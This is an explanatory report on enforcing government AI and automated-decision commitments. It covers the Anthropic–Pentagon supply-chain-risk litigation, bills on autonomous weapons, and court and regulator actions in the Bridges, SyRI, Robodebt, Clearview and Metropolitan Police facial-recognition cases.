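If a defence ministry's policy is vague or easy to waive, a supplier might set firmer limits in its contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried this with the Pentagon. It had a $200 million contract and was the first company to put an advanced commercial model on classified US networks.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but in September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except two. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they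 would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. The Justice Department also said that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. It said the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms,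 not because of the company's opinions.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to contest the designation. Anthropic's restrictions were also open, so the Pentagon knew what it was buying and could have chosen another supplier without blacklisting the company. Another weakness in the government's position is that "all lawful uses" is only as protective as the law, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite.

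Because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts ruled on the dispute, with opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute on military information systems | A broader statute on federal supply chains |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary that might commit sabotage or subversion | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
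| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted US news story. The majority on the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the broader law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson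 dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Despite the company's victory in California, the ban on Claude in Pentagon work remains unless the court rehears the case and reverses the ruling.

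So far, the supplier's conditions have not made up for internal policy's failure to constrain deployment. The Pentagon lost a product because of them, but there is no public evidence that they stopped or changed an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme, and the Pentagon can buy models from other companies. A restriction trained into a model is the most effective kind of condition, because it works even if officials ignore the contract, but the ruling also makes it the riskiest kind for a supplier.

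NSPM-11 has since turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that the military relies on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at suppliers that want to limit government use. An agency can make an exception to keep a supplier for at most a year, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Waivers of the review of autonomous weapons have no such time limit or reporting duty.

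### Attempts to put human judgment into law

Congress could make the Pentagon's commitment harder to waive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

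The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two thirds. The draft's prospects may improve because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, one of the two senators whose text the Senate committee largely adopted, is in line to chair that committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

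International commitments are weaker still. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in November 2026, but the US, Israel and Russia opposed them, and decisions there require consensus. The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals that may turn out to be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

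The same month, after talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike, watching a machine that strikes by itself, or only switching it on, so neither government could easily show that the other had broken the promise.

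### What an outsider can check when reviews are secret

Outsiders can read the directive, check its date and compare officials' public assurances with its wording. Freedom-of-information requests sometimes produce more. Earlier editions of the targeting doctrine became public partly through such requests, although the newest edition available is from 2018. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a particular weapon went through the senior review.

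Some official bodies can see more than outsiders can. GAO got answers from project teams that a journalist would probably not have received. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes, but the defense secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds, and the inspector general must then notify Congress. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September 2026, concerned that weak governance might have led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

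Congressional committees can demand classified briefings, but what they learn depends on what officials are willing to say. The Republican senator Kevin Cramer described one on defence strategy that September as "just sort of dodge and punt", while another Republican said it had answered all his questions (Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*), and the public could not judge who was right.

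Legislators could therefore ask for numbers that they are free to repeat in public:

1. How many weapons have gone through the senior review since January 2023, and at which stage?
2. How many did the officials refuse or send back for changes?
3. How many waivers has the deputy secretary granted, and how many are still in use?
4. How many weapons skipped the review under each exception?

The Pentagon should be able to count from its files how often officials decide that an exception applies, because the directive calls for its acquisition rules to require a written record of each such decision. Publishing totals like these would not reveal what any weapon can do. Civilian agencies already have to publish a similar count of waivers for their unlisted systems.

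## Who outside the agency can enforce a commitment

Legislators can ask a defence ministry how many waivers it has granted, but getting an answer doesn't stop a weapon from being deployed. Some outside bodies have more power over civilian agencies. Courts and data protection regulators can issue orders, while public auditors and ombudsmen mostly make recommendations. The times in the table come from the cases below, except the one on contracts, which is a legal limit.

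| Outside body | What it can order | What sets it in motion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Declares a use unlawful, cancels a decision or approves compensation; in some countries it can set aside legislation | A claim by an affected person or, in some countries, a campaign group | Five months to about two years from the claim |
| Data protection regulator | Tells the agency to stop, change its practice or have data deleted; may fine it | A complaint, a press report or its own inquiry | About a year |
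| Legislature | Changes the law, refuses money or summons officials | Political pressure | No fixed time |
| Royal commission or similar inquiry | Demands documents and testimony, but cannot stop a system or award compensation | A government decides to set one up | Eleven months to report |
| Reviewer of public contracts | Reopens or delays the award of a contract | A complaint by a competing bidder | Up to 100 days in the US |

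In most of these cases, outsiders succeeded by relying on general law, such as privacy, equality or social security law. The agency's internal documents helped prove the breach, but the rulings did not rest on broken promises in them. If that is the usual pattern, someone who finds that an agency has ignored its AI policy should start by looking for a statute, although a recent English case complicates this advice.

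### Bridges: an impact assessment with the wrong premise

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles, and software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force did this about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, first in a Cardiff shopping street and then at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once, but he was able to sue because the police accepted that it had probably scanned him.

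Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020). A barrister's analysis, also titled *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Tomlinson, 2020), calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

The first ground was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", and the law must limit their discretion. One of the force's documents allowed officers to add people to a watchlist "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested them. Nothing limited where they could put the cameras.

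The second ground was the impact assessment. The force had completed one, as the Data Protection Act 2018 requires, but had assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. Because that assumption was wrong, the judges found that the assessment had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights or the measures to reduce them. An agency can therefore complete an assessment and still break the law, so reviewers need to check its assumptions as well as whether it exists.

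Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy may discriminate. The police relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of the alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of those about men, but the officer saw no sign of bias. The judges replied that nobody could measure bias from alerts alone, without knowing how many men and women had walked past. They also rejected three common excuses:

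- **People checked each match.** The judges pointed out that people also misidentify strangers, and that checking matches didn't tell the force whether its software was biased.
- **The vendor kept its training data secret.** That might be understandable commercially, but the force still had to satisfy itself about bias.
- **It was only a trial.** The duty applies to trials too, and arguably matters more at that stage.

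The judges granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, with no damages and no ban. They held that the two deployments were proportionate and noted that there was no clear evidence of bias in this software. The force did not appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary, and it later resumed live facial recognition under new policies.

### SyRI: a court sets the legislation aside

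The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records from different public bodies and look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Privacy groups, a national council of welfare clients and two individuals took the state to court in 2018. The state argued that the SyRI legislation contained enough safeguards (The Hague District Court, 2020).

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The main reason, according to a case note in a Dutch law journal, *AB 2020/236* (2020), was that outsiders could not adequately inspect or check the system. The government had kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside could tell whether the promised safeguards worked. Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the legislation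 did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives.

The Dutch court went further than the English one because the Dutch constitution lets judges set aside legislation that conflicts with a treaty. English judges can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, and Parliament then decides what to do. The Dutch ruling left SyRI without a legal basis, and the government didn't appeal.

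The lawsuit had some of its effect before the judgment. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case. Privacy First has reason to overstate its influence, but the timing is consistent with its account.

### Robodebt: how the system worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. Its calculations were mostly division, so AI policies that exclude software with fixed rules would probably not cover it today.

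Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had compared people's declared income with their tax records since 2001. If someone could not explain a difference, staff asked the employer or bank what the person had earned each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) explains that Robodebt replaced this check with an assumption that people earned their annual income evenly across the year.

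Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then stopped work and claimed a benefit from January to June. The system would average the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights and treat the student as having undeclared income of A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. Centrelink would demand repayment unless the student could find old payslips or bank statements.

Without the human check, the number of potential debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

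### The warnings that didn't stop it

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes much of the evidence, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) adds more:

- **Late 2014:** lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.
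- **February 2015:** a briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law.
- **March 2015:** a Cabinet committee approved a version that did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.
- **January 2017:** after public criticism, the Department of Human Services paused the scheme to fix its problems.
- **April 2017:** the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed.
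- **September 2019:** the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation.

The Ombudsman's conclusion did harm, because the government could cite it in reply to critics. The commission found in March 2026 that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. An outside body that depends on the agency's own account can protect the system it is supposed to check.

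A tribunal also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept the scheme going. Few people reached the tribunal. Centrelink formally reviewed only 1.1% of the debts, and the reviewers often used averaging again.

### The test case and the settlements

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, whom Centrelink had told to repay A$3,725. Within a week the agency cut the debt to A$603. It later reduced the debt to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. An agency can avoid a ruling by giving in to each person who sues, so Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case in June for Deanna Amato.

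Centrelink then obtained Amato's payslips and found that it had overpaid her A$1.48. Two weeks before the hearing, it told staff to stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the demand was invalid. The Social Security Act requires a decision-maker to be satisfied that a person owes a debt. An annual average could not show what Amato had earned in particular fortnights, so the conclusion that she owed a debt was irrational. Because there was no debt, Centrelink also had no right to add a 10% penalty or take her tax refund.

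A class action followed, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to refund the money it had recovered. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

That evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which a newly elected government set up in August 2022, as it had promised in its election campaign. The commission reported that it issued 180 notices demanding documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Its July 2023 report made 57 recommendations and found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services in 2015, "allowed Cabinet to be misled".

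A royal commission cannot award compensation, but this one made the class action much stronger. Many of the documents had not been available to the claimants' lawyers in 2021, and they supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew or didn't care that they were acting unlawfully, and that they foresaw the harm or were reckless about it.

On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. He thought the case for misfeasance was particularly strong from 2017 onwards, but the parties settled, so no court has ruled that any official committed it.

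About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 instead of an individual assessment. The court expects the last assessed payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

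Few individuals have faced consequences. The anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because the key admissions they made in its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

### A regulator's order to the Swedish police

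A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Sweden's privacy regulator opened an inquiry after press reports that police staff had used Clearview AI, an American service that identifies faces by searching a huge collection of internet photographs. A few employees had used it without authorisation, so it had not gone through any approval process.

In February 2021 the regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for processing biometric data unlawfully and not carrying out the impact assessment that the law requires. It also ordered them to train their staff, inform the people affected where secrecy rules allowed, and ensure as far as possible that Clearview erased the data. The regulator was able to act on the use of a tool that would not have appeared on any AI register, but only after journalists had exposed it.

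Only some commissioners have enforcement powers. At the time of the Bridges case, England had an Information Commissioner who could enforce data protection law and a Surveillance Camera Commissioner who could only encourage compliance with a code, review the code and give advice. Before complaining to a regulator, it helps to check whether it has enforcement powers.

### Legislatures and contracts

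Legislatures have the widest powers, but they usually act late and may support expanding the technology as well as regulating it. *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, welcomes the UK government's promise to put a legal framework for police facial recognition before Parliament, but the government also plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. In Australia, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government announced legislation to exempt Robodebt compensation from tax and income tests. Courts could approve the payments, but legislation was needed to keep them from reducing recipients' benefits.

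Procurement rules give outsiders limited power to enforce a commitment. A contract can give an agency the right to test a vendor's software. That right is valuable because, in Bridges, the police could not excuse their ignorance of bias by citing the vendor's secrecy. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so if the agency never uses its right to test, a citizen cannot use it instead.

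Competing companies have more opportunity. In the US, a disappointed bidder can protest to GAO, which must decide within 100 days, and the protest usually puts the contract on hold. But the bidder has to show that the agency broke the rules of the competition, so a bidder who lost fairly can't use a protest to complain that the winning system is unsafe.

### When a court will use an internal policy

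Suppose a US immigration officer wrongly detains someone because of a match from Mobile Fortify, the face-recognition app that ICE launched without a finished impact assessment. Because M-25-21 gives the public no rights, the person would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures. The lack of a finished assessment might still help show that the agency had ignored a known risk.

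Other legal systems offer different grounds:

| Legal system | Main grounds | Use of internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| England | Human rights, data protection, equality duty, general rules on official decisions | Published policies can form part of the law that limits an authority |
| EU countries | Data protection, the EU's rights charter, the European Convention; AI Act duties from December 2027 | A missing or poor assessment can itself be a breach if the law requires one |
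| Australia | Whether legislation allowed the decision; compensation claims | Mainly as evidence of what officials did and knew |
| United States | The constitution, statutes and the rule against arbitrary decisions | Binding regulations can be enforced; M-25-21 disclaims any such effect |

English law gives internal policies unusual force. A public authority must normally follow its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners because it had applied a secret policy that conflicted with its published one. The two claimants received £1 each because they would have been detained anyway under the published policy.

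Australian courts are more reluctant to hold the government to what a policy promises, and Australia has no national bill of rights. Robodebt's victims therefore based their arguments on what the Social Security Act required. Internal legal advice mattered in their later claim because it suggested officials knew the scheme was unlawful.

Codes of practice can have limited legal force. English police must take account of the Surveillance Camera Code. Breaching it does not by itself make a force liable, but if the force ignored it, a court may take that into account.

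### The Metropolitan Police case

The High Court's April 2026 ruling on London's Metropolitan Police is an exception to the pattern, because the internal policy was more than evidence. Officers had stopped and held Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, after the force's facial recognition system misidentified him. He brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national equality regulator, supported it. Thompson and Carlo argued, as Bridges had, that the policy left the police too much discretion.

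This time the police won. The judges found that the policy contained "adequate and lawful constraints" on where officers could use the cameras and whom they could look for, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Lawful use of the cameras therefore depended on the police's internal policy, and they would risk losing the next case if they abandoned it or left officers free to ignore it.

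The lawsuit also led to a material change in the policy before the ruling, even though the claimants lost. Big Brother Watch reports that the force reviewed its rules after the case began, and in September 2024 removed broad watchlist categories such as victims and "associates" of people on the list. The group was a party to the case, but readers can check the changes by comparing the two versions of the policy. Centrelink similarly gave up averaging before Amato's hearing.

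The judges said that the claimants had only "faintly asserted" racial discrimination by the cameras, and left open the possibility that a claim with proper evidence would succeed. Thompson, who had separately received a payment from the police, said he would appeal. In June the force announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a pilot in Croydon, similar cameras had scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

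Someone who wants to enforce an internal promise can check whether the agency's compliance with a law depends on keeping it. If an English council promises that a caseworker will review every automated refusal of housing support, the promise may matter under data protection law, the equality duty and the rule that authorities follow their published policies. Someone challenging a refusal should save a copy of the policy as it stood on the date of the refusal and get advice quickly, because a claim for judicial review in England must usually start within three months.
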